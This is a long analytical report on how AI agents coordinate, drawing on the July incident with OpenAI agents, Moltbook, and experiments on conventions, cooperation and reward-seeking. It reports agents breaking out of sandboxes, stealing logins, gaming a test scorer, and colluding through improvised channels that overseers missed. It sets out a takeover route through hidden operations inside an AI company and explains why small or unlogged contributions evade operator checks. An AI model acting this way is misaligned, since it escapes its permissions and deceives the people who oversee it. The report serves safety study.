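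OpenAI had also trained its models to work together in some settings, using an official tool. The company thinks this habit carried over to situations without the tool. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that agents had occasionally improvised channels during training, and that training then reinforced this. The July agents may therefore have been repeating something they had learned rather than discovering cooperation on their own.

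Agents were also more likely to discuss hard tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with hard tasks had more reason to seek help, but they may also have worked longer, which would have given them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent did, so the effects of need and time are hard to separate.

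The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later experiment, the company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But that experiment measured break-ins, and agents might still cooperate in other ways under the same safeguards.

### Whether a shared task made the difference

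Simon attributes the contrast with Moltbook to whether the members were "at leisure or under duress", arguing that agents organize when a hard task gives them something at stake. This explanation draws on research into disasters. When people lose their usual means of communication, they gather on whatever channel still works, form new groups and improvise rules. Simon had studied this in people, for example on Twitter during the 2013 Westgate mall siege in Nairobi, and recognized the pattern in the OpenAI agents.

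The comparison is useful, but the three groups differed in several ways at once.

| | Moltbook | Wiki incident | Cache incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | None set by the site | Timed research questions | Security tasks, many of them impossible |
| **Contact with other agents** | Encouraged | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| **Models** | Many, chosen by operators | From OpenAI | Two from OpenAI |
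| **Typical activity** | Brief visits on a timer | Short timed tasks | Long runs, many lasting days |
| **Evidence available** | Public posts | Public posts | Messages and private reasoning |
| **Agents risking their own task for others** | None documented | None documented | Many cases |

Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast. Agents that work continuously for days can divide a project more easily than agents that wake every few hours. The internal research model may also have been better at organizing than the models available in January. The evidence for the two cases is also unequal. If investigators had seen only the public posts from July, they would have missed most of the reasoning behind the self-risking acts, and similar acts on the wiki could have gone unnoticed.

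The explanation only partly fits the wiki incident. Its agents also had tasks and constraints, but nobody has documented anything like PHASEONE[big] among them. A task may be enough to make agents share answers, but they may need long runs or a common obstacle before they divide up the work. Simon treats the idea as a hypothesis and says testing it would require varying the pressure of the task. Simon also notes that the two incidents aren't independent confirmation because they share a developer.

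OpenAI had given the July agents hundreds of separate tasks, with no reward for helping anyone else, so "shared task" is also a slightly misleading description of what they had. They created the shared project themselves after deciding that they all faced the same scorer. Observers of future networks may therefore need to look for common obstacles as well as assigned common goals, since even an imagined obstacle can lead agents to organize.

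Clark (2026) argues more broadly in *Import AI 472* that more capable agents will increasingly create their own communication systems and form temporary collectives, and that both could help them develop goals of their own. Boards appeared repeatedly in OpenAI's systems, which supports the prediction about communication and collectives, at least for that company's models. The claim about goals goes beyond the July evidence, in which agents mostly adopted one another's goals as steps toward passing a test.

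Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had a starker personal view, that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating by single agents known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the route Cotra has in mind, agents would first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, then draw newer and more capable models into it until it controlled the company's work. Cotra expects that leading agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, but does not expect a takeover by then.

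In July, agents did show some of the ingredients, such as recruiting newcomers and passing work to a successor. But "more than halfway" is an impression, since there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The agents made little effort to hide from people, as Cotra acknowledges, and they were trying to get a passing score, not control of OpenAI. The investigation did not cover whether similar agents would pursue a larger aim with the same persistence.

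A more modest interpretation is that these agents were near-copies of one model trying very hard to finish their tasks, and talked to one another because it helped. This explains most of the motives they stated. It is less convincing for the agents that crashed their own runs, or for one that said it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the swarm. Similarity may help explain these cases, because an agent might treat a copy's success almost as its own, but the transcripts also show agents bargaining, objecting and putting pressure on one another.

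The agents resembled one another, which is a good reason not to expect the same behavior from a mixed population like Moltbook's. That reason is weaker for companies that run thousands of copies of one model, as OpenAI was doing in July.

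## Experiments on group size, memory and shared conventions

The agents in the July attack came from the same developer, ran for a long time and faced a common obstacle, and nobody can rerun the incident with only one of those conditions changed. In an experiment, researchers can choose the model, decide what each agent remembers, set the rewards and repeat the run dozens of times. But the tasks are much simpler, and in the best-known of these experiments agents only have to pick a letter.

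### How a group settles on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, which Baronchelli and others had already tried with people. All the agents in a group ran on the same model.

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points.
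3. Both choose a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records and picks another pair.

The prompt describes a game against one other player and doesn't mention a group, and no agent learns which letter is most popular. Even so, groups running on three of the four models agreed on a single letter by about the fifteenth population round, a unit that scales with group size. Groups running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of population rounds.

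Suppose that agents can choose only the letters Q and M. In a test of Llama 3.1, an agent that matched its partner in its first encounter kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. These two habits alone do not produce agreement, because when an agent using Q meets one using M, they swap letters and the group still has as many of each as before.

The difference comes from the longer record. An agent that had matched once and then failed was more likely to keep its letter than one that had only failed. Agents using the more common letter have more matches on record, so they keep it more often while others switch to it, and its lead grows.

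### Preferences that appear only in groups

When tested alone with an empty record, Llama 3.1 chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, about what chance would give, yet all 40 groups settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

The preference for M appears once an agent has some history. An agent that played Q and saw M, then switched to M and saw Q, had failed once with each letter. It chose M next 55% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose M 85% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, the two figures would add up to 100%. By the third encounter, agents chose M 56% of the time overall, and further encounters strengthened the preference.

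| Model | Groups settling on M and on Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The evidence is weaker for Claude than for the others, because 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

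Larger groups of agents are more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. Larger groups had stronger preferences, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When the words were "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two, although single agents had nearly identical preferences across all four models.

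*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that above this size the shared word is "social scaffolding" rather than a norm, because groups that start in the same conditions can no longer end up with different conventions. Two large groups running on the same model could therefore adopt the same convention without any contact, so an outside observer who finds it in both has weak evidence that one group learned it from the other.

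Moltbook's agents ran on various models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that when different models play naming games together, the group adopts the stronger model's convention. A custom that spreads across a forum of mixed models may therefore reflect the habits of the strongest one, even if its agents are not trying to lead.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always used the other one. The whole group switched if there were enough of these committed agents; otherwise, most agents kept the old letter. The last two columns of the table give the smallest number of committed agents that made the group switch. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs each.

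Claude's figure of 21% is close to the 25% that an earlier experiment found with people. When 21% of agents are committed, an ordinary agent meets one in about a fifth of its encounters, so there is about a 70% chance that its record of its last five encounters includes at least one committed agent. The committed agents resemble the person in Granovetter's crowd who would riot even if no one else did. Unlike the rest of that crowd, the other agents respond to their own recent partners and never see how many have switched.

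The table shows why 25% is not a general rule for agents. One committed agent in 48 could move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, but moving it back took six. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q with no committed agents at all. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found an even larger gap in a DeepSeek model, where 3% of agents could replace one convention with another but reversing the change took more than 63%. They also found that a minority too small to impose its convention directly can sometimes succeed in two steps, by first moving the group to a third convention that is easier to displace, but fewer than a tenth of the two-step routes reduced the total number of committed agents required.

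Committed agents can also disrupt a group's agreement without establishing a new one. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), they cut the share of groups reaching consensus from 90.7% to 16.7% for one small model. The share fell less for two other models, and the groups' average final position hardly changed.

These experiments do not explain why an agent would be committed, because the researchers programmed it to be. Outside the laboratory, the obvious equivalent is an operator giving many agents the same fixed instruction.

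### Whether the models already knew the game

The agents may have been reproducing text about coordination from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the prompt to 14 models and asked whether it reminded them of anything. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best strategy after a match is to repeat the same move. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

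*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that the models thought they had a single partner. If every agent stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. A memorized strategy of keeping the winning letter also can't explain why groups gave up an established letter under pressure from a minority.

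The reply is convincing about the group's path to agreement, but general knowledge of such games may still have helped. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that groups also agreed quickly when every agent saw the names in the same order, because the agents already leaned toward the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had randomized the order from the start, so this problem does not affect their result.

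The source of agents' ability to coordinate matters less for predicting their behavior than for explaining how conventions arise, because agents that learned to coordinate by reading about it still coordinate. The source matters more in unfamiliar situations, where agents may have nothing to recall.

### How large a group can agree

Naming-game agents learn about the group one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) instead showed each agent the current opinions of all the others. There were two meaningless opinions, and half the group started with each. The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, gave it the full list of opinions and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, so they could respond only to the current list.

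Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, meaning its share of the group minus the other's share. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where *β* is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. For a small lead, this is roughly ½(1 + *βm*). The first opinion's share of the group is exactly ½(1 + *m*). When *β* is 1, agents therefore choose each opinion about as often as it already occurs, and the lead does not grow. A lasting majority needs a *β* above 1. For example, with a 60–40 split and a *β* of 2, an agent picks the larger side 69% of the time, so the lead increases.

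Unanimity is harder to reach because an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2*β*) even when everyone else agrees. A group of *N* agents will therefore usually contain a dissenter unless *N*e^(−2*β*) is below about 1. This requires *β* to exceed ½ ln *N*, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

The required force rises with group size, while the actual force fell for most models, so each model had a maximum group size. In 2024 this was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its maximum at 1,000, the largest group tested. The maximum grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues compared it with the limit of about 200 people in informal human groups, but that limit concerns how many relationships a person can maintain, whereas the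 agents only had to read a list.

Those models are now old. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on six models and found no limit for the two strongest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Both followed even a slim majority however long the list was. A third model, from DeepSeek, had a steady *β* of about 1.9. Itkin counts it as having no limit too, because a majority can sustain itself at any group size. Under the stricter test of unanimity, however, its limit is about 45 agents.

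Itkin attributes the older limits to trouble reading long lists, since GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling once the prompt included the totals. But GPT-4o could identify the more common opinion in a long list when asked directly, and De Marzo and colleagues had found no serious difficulty with counting. The model apparently could count the opinions but did not do so reliably when choosing its own. Either way, a posted tally removes the limit, so a large group of agents may need only one member to keep a count that everyone can see.

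### Agreement without sacrifice

In the naming game, an agent that adopts its partner's letter gains points at once and gives up nothing. No agent can do better by leaving the work to others, so there is no free-rider problem. There is none in De Marzo's experiment either, because the opinions agents adopt carry no reward. These experiments show that agents can coordinate in large groups without a leader, but they provide very little evidence about whether an agent would risk its own task for others, as some did in July.

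In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) added a conflict of interest. They placed 36 agents in a network where each could see only its neighbors' choices. The agents had 50 rounds to agree unanimously on red or blue. Half would receive £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half would receive the reverse. Without agreement, no agent would receive anything.

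Groups of agents running on six older open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%). Groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack, agreed in 129 of 180 (72%). Its agents gave way more readily when most of their neighbors disagreed with them. They often agreed even when they could not send messages, but they failed in all 30 games played without messages on a network of nine tight clusters of four. They agreed in 86% of the remaining games. The comparison with the open models is not exact because GPT-5.6 Sol did not play under every condition.

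An agent that accepts its less favored color earns five pence less than if it got its way, but 15 pence more than if the group reached no agreement. An agent may be tempted to hold out, but it cannot free ride, because one dissenter leaves everybody with nothing.

A public goods game has a real free-rider problem. In Bin Tareaf's version, each of four agents receives 20 points and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. Every point contributed returns 0.4 points to each agent, so the group gets back 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4 (in Olson's terms, *B* = 1.6, *n* = 4 and *c* = 1). If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends with 32 points instead of 20, but an agent that keeps its points while the other three contribute everything ends with 44.

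In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but none matched human contributions by the end. Small changes in presentation could also greatly affect cooperation. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Of everything Bin Tareaf tested on twelve open models, only the formation of conventions held up well under such changes. Results about costly cooperation are therefore much harder to generalize across models or prompts.

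### What an agent can see of the past

"Memory" can mean three things for an agent. One is the context of a single run, the text the model receives as input while it works. Another is the set of files an agent keeps and rereads in later sessions, such as OpenClaw's daily notes. A third is a record the group shares, such as a message board, a list of reputations or advice left for newcomers. A developer can expand any of these without changing the others.

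In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see in games where an agent gives up some of its own payoff to cooperate. Two or three agents running on the same model played for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt told them to aim for the highest total over the long term. The table shows how often four of the seven models cooperated in the public goods game.

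| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |

Agents usually needed some memory to cooperate. Without it, an agent cannot reward a partner for cooperating, and most models hardly cooperated in this game. Extending the history beyond a few rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

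Liu and colleagues suggest that one bad round stays visible too long. Suppose a player defects by accident in 1% of rounds and its partner retaliates whenever it can see a defection. The visible record contains no defections 98% of the time if it covers two rounds, but only 45% of the time if it covers 80. Each retaliation then adds another defection to the record.

An experiment with edited histories supports this explanation. The researchers kept 80 rounds in view but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the history, rather than its length, had reduced cooperation. When the researchers paired an agent that saw 80 rounds with one that saw only two, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points in one pairing on Llama 4 Scout.

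Reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where it had the largest effect on Llama 3.3 70B, the model cooperated in every round when it answered immediately, but in only 6.9% of rounds when it first had to reason about an 80-round history. Its reasoning could focus on old defections and include justifications for revenge. But some styles of reasoning could protect cooperation. After Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of thinking about long-term benefits, taken only from the public goods game, cooperation rose in all four games.

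The experiments used very small groups of mostly older open models, with three runs per setting. They show that longer memory can preserve grudges, but not how often this would happen among the latest models or in groups of hundreds.

### Notes that an agent keeps

Researchers have learned less about the files that agents keep for themselves. Jones and colleagues gave each agent a private diary of its reasons for earlier choices. Because every agent had one, the experiment can't show what effect the diaries had. The diaries also covered only the last ten rounds, while an agent on OpenClaw can keep its notes for months.

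The edited histories suggest checking what agents leave out when they write their own notes. An agent might record that a partner was unreliable but not that the failure was an accident, or it might keep only the lesson that cooperation had been beneficial. Two agents with equally long notes could then treat the same partner quite differently.

### Records that a group shares

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes studied how cooperation changes over successive generations of agents. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. The program pairs agents at random and makes one of them the donor. The recipient gets double whatever the donor gives up, which creates another free-rider problem.

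Agents could draw on two shared records to help them cooperate. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation, so an agent that gave little could face consequences even if it never met the same partner again. After each game, the better-performing half survived and advised new agents before those agents wrote their strategies. Under these same rules, cooperation rose over ten generations among agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably on Gemini 1.5 and fell on GPT-4o.

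Selection may not have caused these changes. As *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out, a model might make strategies more generous every time it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive. A control group with random survival would help separate the two explanations.

Reputation matters more as groups grow, because an agent is less likely to meet the same partner twice. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) explains that helping those who have helped others requires the group to keep assessing everyone's reputation and sharing the results. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that in the first paper's experiments, gossip in ordinary language could sustain cooperation among self-interested agents when they read one another's messages before acting. Moltbook seems to have lacked shared assessments of reputation, since its agents could not agree on who was influential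 there. In the cache incident, by contrast, agents handed over working notes, and agents that arrived later could learn from the board.

A shared record can spread a mistake as easily as a useful fact. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, groups of agents using four of the eight models reliably came to agree confidently on false claims after discussing them. Larger models were not always safer. Groups using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen came to believe the claims, while groups using a 3-billion-parameter version did not. A false accusation in a reputation list could also turn a whole group against an innocent agent, and newcomers would receive the accusation without having seen the evidence.

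## What more autonomy and more resources would change

An agent that remembers who helped it still needs time, permission and the means to help in return. Few agents on Moltbook had much time. Most that posted in its first two weeks did so fewer than five times. Agents have since gained autonomy and resources, though unevenly.

### Measuring autonomy and resources

Autonomy covers how long an agent works without a new instruction, how much it may do without asking, and whether it has an aim that outlasts one exchange. Message records show the time between instructions. An observer can list what the agent may do without approval, such as sending email, spending money or starting other agents. A lasting aim is harder to verify. One test is to stop mentioning the aim, such as starting a religion, and count how many of the agent's later sessions include work toward it.

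Resources are an agent's computing budget, money, accounts and tools. The computing budget limits how much the agent can read and write before its run ends. An agent can have plenty of resources and little autonomy, like a shopping assistant that has its owner's credit card but waits for instructions.

The table compares a typical Moltbook agent with agents that companies ran on long jobs later in the year.

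| | Moltbook agent, February 2026 | Company agents on long jobs, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unattended work** | Brief visits, every four hours at first and later every 30 minutes | 21 hours in an Anthropic project, days in OpenAI's July tests |
| **Permissions** | Set by the operator, often including a browser and the command line | Set by the company; narrow in the July tests, until agents broke out |
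| **Lasting aim** | Whatever its text files recorded | An assigned task for the whole run |
| **Computing budget** | Paid for by the operator | Paid for by the company, and very uneven in July |
| **Money and accounts** | A Moltbook account, plus any logins or payment details the operator supplied | Whatever the company supplied, plus stolen logins in July |

Many Moltbook agents nominally had wider permissions than the July agents, which were supposed to work alone on one flaw in one program but organized anyway. Long runs and hard tasks may therefore matter more than broad permissions, although the two groups differed in too many other ways to be sure.

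### Task length and computing capacity

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of tasks that agents can complete by how long the tasks take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind many Moltbook agents, had a horizon of about five hours, slightly longer than the four hours Alexander gave. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's corrected figure for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, is about 12 hours, and that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

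These numbers are rough. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. When METR last added a model to its public list, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Ten more months of the same trend would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to about 60 by December, but that extrapolation goes beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

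A time horizon indicates how ambitious a project agents could carry out once they had agreed on it, not how long an agent spends working alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours might take an agent only a few. An agent can also run for days on a task it never solves, as many did in July.

Capacity to run agents has also grown quickly. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates this growth from chip sales and measurements of how fast chips run agents, covering all AI chips sold up to mid-2026. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, and most of the difference came from newer chips that run agents more efficiently. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, expects the pace to slow.

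More total capacity may not mean more for each agent. If capacity and the number of agents both grow 4.6-fold, each agent has the same budget as before. Some users are certainly spending more on their agents, however. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. Doubling every month would multiply use by 4,096 in a year, so that rate cannot last long, and it describes one unusually well-supplied company.

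In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on hardware built with the memory chips projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. Agents using the most capable current models could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of a week, that is roughly 33 to 167 million agents running at once. With a cheaper model the estimate is 1.9 billion. Li and Bye caution that slow data center construction could delay the hardware and that demand might not keep up.

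The forecast covers what the hardware could support, not whether the agents would be in contact with each other, and most would presumably have separate jobs. Even in July, when tens of thousands of agents used the same software store, only about 1,200 organized through it.

### Aims that last longer than a conversation

A lasting aim gives agents a reason to coordinate. On Moltbook, ClaudeAlliance proposed a strike a month in advance, so every agent that agreed would have had to carry the plan through many sessions. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance each day of keeping the plan in its notes and still intending to follow it. Its chance of taking part after 30 days is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With a daily chance of 99.5%, its chance of taking part is about 86%. To get 1,000 strikers, an organizer would need to recruit about 4,700 agents in the first case and 1,160 in the second.

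An aim can also outlast the agent that had it, as PHASEONE10841's did when a newcomer took over its project.

But persistence helps an agent pursue whatever aim it has. An assistant that remembers its operator's deadline has a better reason to refuse to join a strike than one that has forgotten its task. More persistent agents would therefore cooperate more easily on a shared aim, but they would also be harder to draw away from their own.

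### When helping costs 20% of a budget, and when it costs 1%

A larger budget can remove the free-rider problem even when agents care only about their own tasks. Suppose an agent can spend two hours of computing time writing a tool that other agents can use. The tool adds a total of 50 percentage points to the agents' chances of passing their tests, split equally among them. In a group of 100, each agent, including the tool's author, gains half a point.

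Now suppose that every 1% of its budget an agent gives away lowers its own chance of passing by 0.4 points.

| | Budget of 10 hours | Budget of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget the tool uses | 20% | 1% |
| Cost to the agent's own chance of passing | 8 points | 0.4 points |
| Its gain in a group of 100 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Decision if it cares only about its own task | Decline | Contribute |
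| Largest group in which it would contribute | 6 | 124 |

The tool is equally useful in both cases, and the group gains far more than the agent loses. The larger budget changes the decision because two hours are now a small part of what the agent has.

The result depends on the agent having time to spare. If its task needs 199 of its 200 hours, giving away two hours could make it fail. As developers give agents bigger budgets, they also give them harder tasks, so the spare time may not grow. A good estimate of how willing agents are to help would need to account for how much computing capacity their own work requires, not only how much they have in total.

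Plentiful computing power should make agents more willing to write tools and answer questions, but it could make them less willing to risk their own runs for the group. The July agents that volunteered to test something that might crash their runs usually had little budget left. An agent with 200 hours left would lose much more if its run ended.

### Tools, money and accounts

Tools let agents act on their agreements. If 1,000 agents agree to boycott a supplier but can only post, the result is 1,000 posts, whereas if they also order their operators' supplies, the supplier loses 1,000 customers. The agreement may be no stronger in the second case, and each agent may even have given it less thought.

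An agent with money can pay other agents to contribute to an aim they do not share. One Moltbook agent did a promotional job for a dollar. An agent with a payment account and $1,000 could offer the same deal to 1,000 others. It would still need a reason to spend the money this way, and its operator would probably notice.

An agent with many accounts can pass for many agents. By posting from 20 accounts, it could draw in agents whose threshold, in Granovetter's sense of how many others must act before they join, is 20 or lower. Those agents would be real participants, and there might then be enough of them to draw in more.

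The public data on Moltbook do not record how much its agents could spend or which outside accounts they could use. Some clearly had wide access, since Wiz found passwords for other services in their private messages. The July agents obtained part of their access by breaking in, so the permissions an agent starts with do not firmly limit what it can use later. An agent that starts with fewer accounts and tools must still do more before it can affect anything outside.

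### Training as a source of shared aims

An agent's aims come from its training as well as from operators and text files. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model may learn to do the task properly, or it may learn to figure out what the grader scores highly and produce that. Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards good work, the two kinds of model behave the same way.

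In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership valued finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

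They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke the promise about as often before it read any documents, so most of the gap came from it becoming more honest once it believed the grader wanted honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, siding with the grader also became more common on average as training went on, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

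These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the product OpenAI released. The effect also may not generalize to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so both results could be right.

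Reward-seeking would explain much of what the July agents did, since nearly all of those whose reasons the investigators classified joined the attack to get information about the scorer. However, the July agents ran on newer models than o3, and nobody has published the same test on the research model that most of them used.

#### How training can spread a habit nobody rewarded

Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that no grader checks for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection. Let *s* be how strongly one answer shows a trait, and let *ω* be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. If training does not alter how a given answer scores on the trait, the trait's average level *T* changes by

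Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

The covariance is positive when training favors answers that show the trait, for whatever reason.

Suppose agents ask one another for help in 20% of training runs, and these runs score higher because the help is useful. If a training step multiplies the probability of these runs by 1.2, it must multiply the probability of the other runs by 0.95. The covariance between asking for help and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so agents now ask for help in 24% of runs, even though the grader rewarded only correct answers.

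Soubki and colleagues checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Traits that tended to accompany good answers spread, and those that tended to accompany bad answers declined. A trait absent from every answer could not spread. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic and measured how much a user's wrong hint swayed its answers. The equation closely predicted how this influence changed, even though the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The improvised channels that OpenAI's training had reinforced before July fit the same pattern, although Soubki and colleagues did not study cooperation.

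*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, since paying attention to the grader can help on both a coding test and a biology test. *Physics of RL* reached the same hypothesis in a simple mathematical model, where enough variety let reward-seeking dominate even if it started out very rare. If this is right, developers who train models on a wider range of tasks may unintentionally make reward-seeking more common. The prediction for large models still needs testing.

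#### Having the same kind of aim is not having a common aim

Redwood Research points out in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that a reward-seeking agent generally cares about the reward for its own current actions, so many copies of the same model do not share a goal, and one can succeed while another fails. They would help one another when that raised their own scores, as most of the July agents apparently expected, and could be opponents when it did not. Redwood Research also argues that many such AIs would be satisfied with little, which suggests that a developer could often offer them more than a group of agents could.

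Training can give thousands of agents similar habits and wants, but it does not fully explain why the July agents had a common project. They had one because they also believed that the same scorer was blocking all of them.

### Agents with different owners

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Soubki and colleagues tested agents that belonged to different people. Such agents may still run on the same model and so share its training. Moltbook had about 17,000 owners in its first days, but only a few models were widely used there. A tendency to cooperate that comes from training could therefore appear in agents whose owners don't know of one another.

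Conflicts between operators may still keep their agents from acting together. Suppose a buyer and a seller each send an agent to agree on the price of a used car, and both agents run on the same model. If each tries to please its own operator, their shared training makes them equally determined opponents. But the agents of all the sellers in a town would share an interest in high prices. Conflict between operators can therefore prevent one large coalition and still allow several smaller ones.

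Cooperation is also less certain when agents run on different models, because an agent can't assume that others will reason as it does. The naming experiments suggest that these differences are less of an obstacle to shared conventions, since a stronger model can get others to adopt its convention. But the agents in those experiments gave up nothing by switching, and operators are likely to object when cooperation uses up resources they paid for.

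Operators have a reason to check what their agents are doing because agents cost money to run. In its analysis of whether a computing shortage is coming, Epoch AI expects rising demand to push up the price of the most capable models, particularly for the long jobs that agents do, while ordinary users move to smaller, cheaper models. It also expects efficiency gains to quickly make those smaller models as capable as today's best. A shortage would reduce the spare computing capacity that lets agents help others at little cost, though perhaps only for a while.

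Operators are less likely to notice a contribution that is a small share of their bill. Someone who spends $1,000 a month on an agent would probably ask questions if $200 of it went to helping strangers, but could easily miss $10. The larger budget that made the agent willing to contribute in the earlier example would therefore also make the contribution harder to spot.

Permissions and logging can hinder collective action even when operators ignore costs. An agent that needs approval to open an account or contact an unfamiliar agent cannot join a distant project unless somebody agrees. This protection weakens if the operator approves every request without reading it, or if the agent finds a route that nobody thought to close, such as the folder names in July. Logs let people reconstruct what happened, as investigators of the July attack did, but they prevent little unless a person or program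 reads them in time. OpenAI's agents organized for days even though the company had their transcripts.

### Large teams with an assigned aim

Some of the largest groups of cooperating agents work together because people told them to. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that scientists adapted for editing genes. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly as many hours as one person works in ten years at a full-time job.

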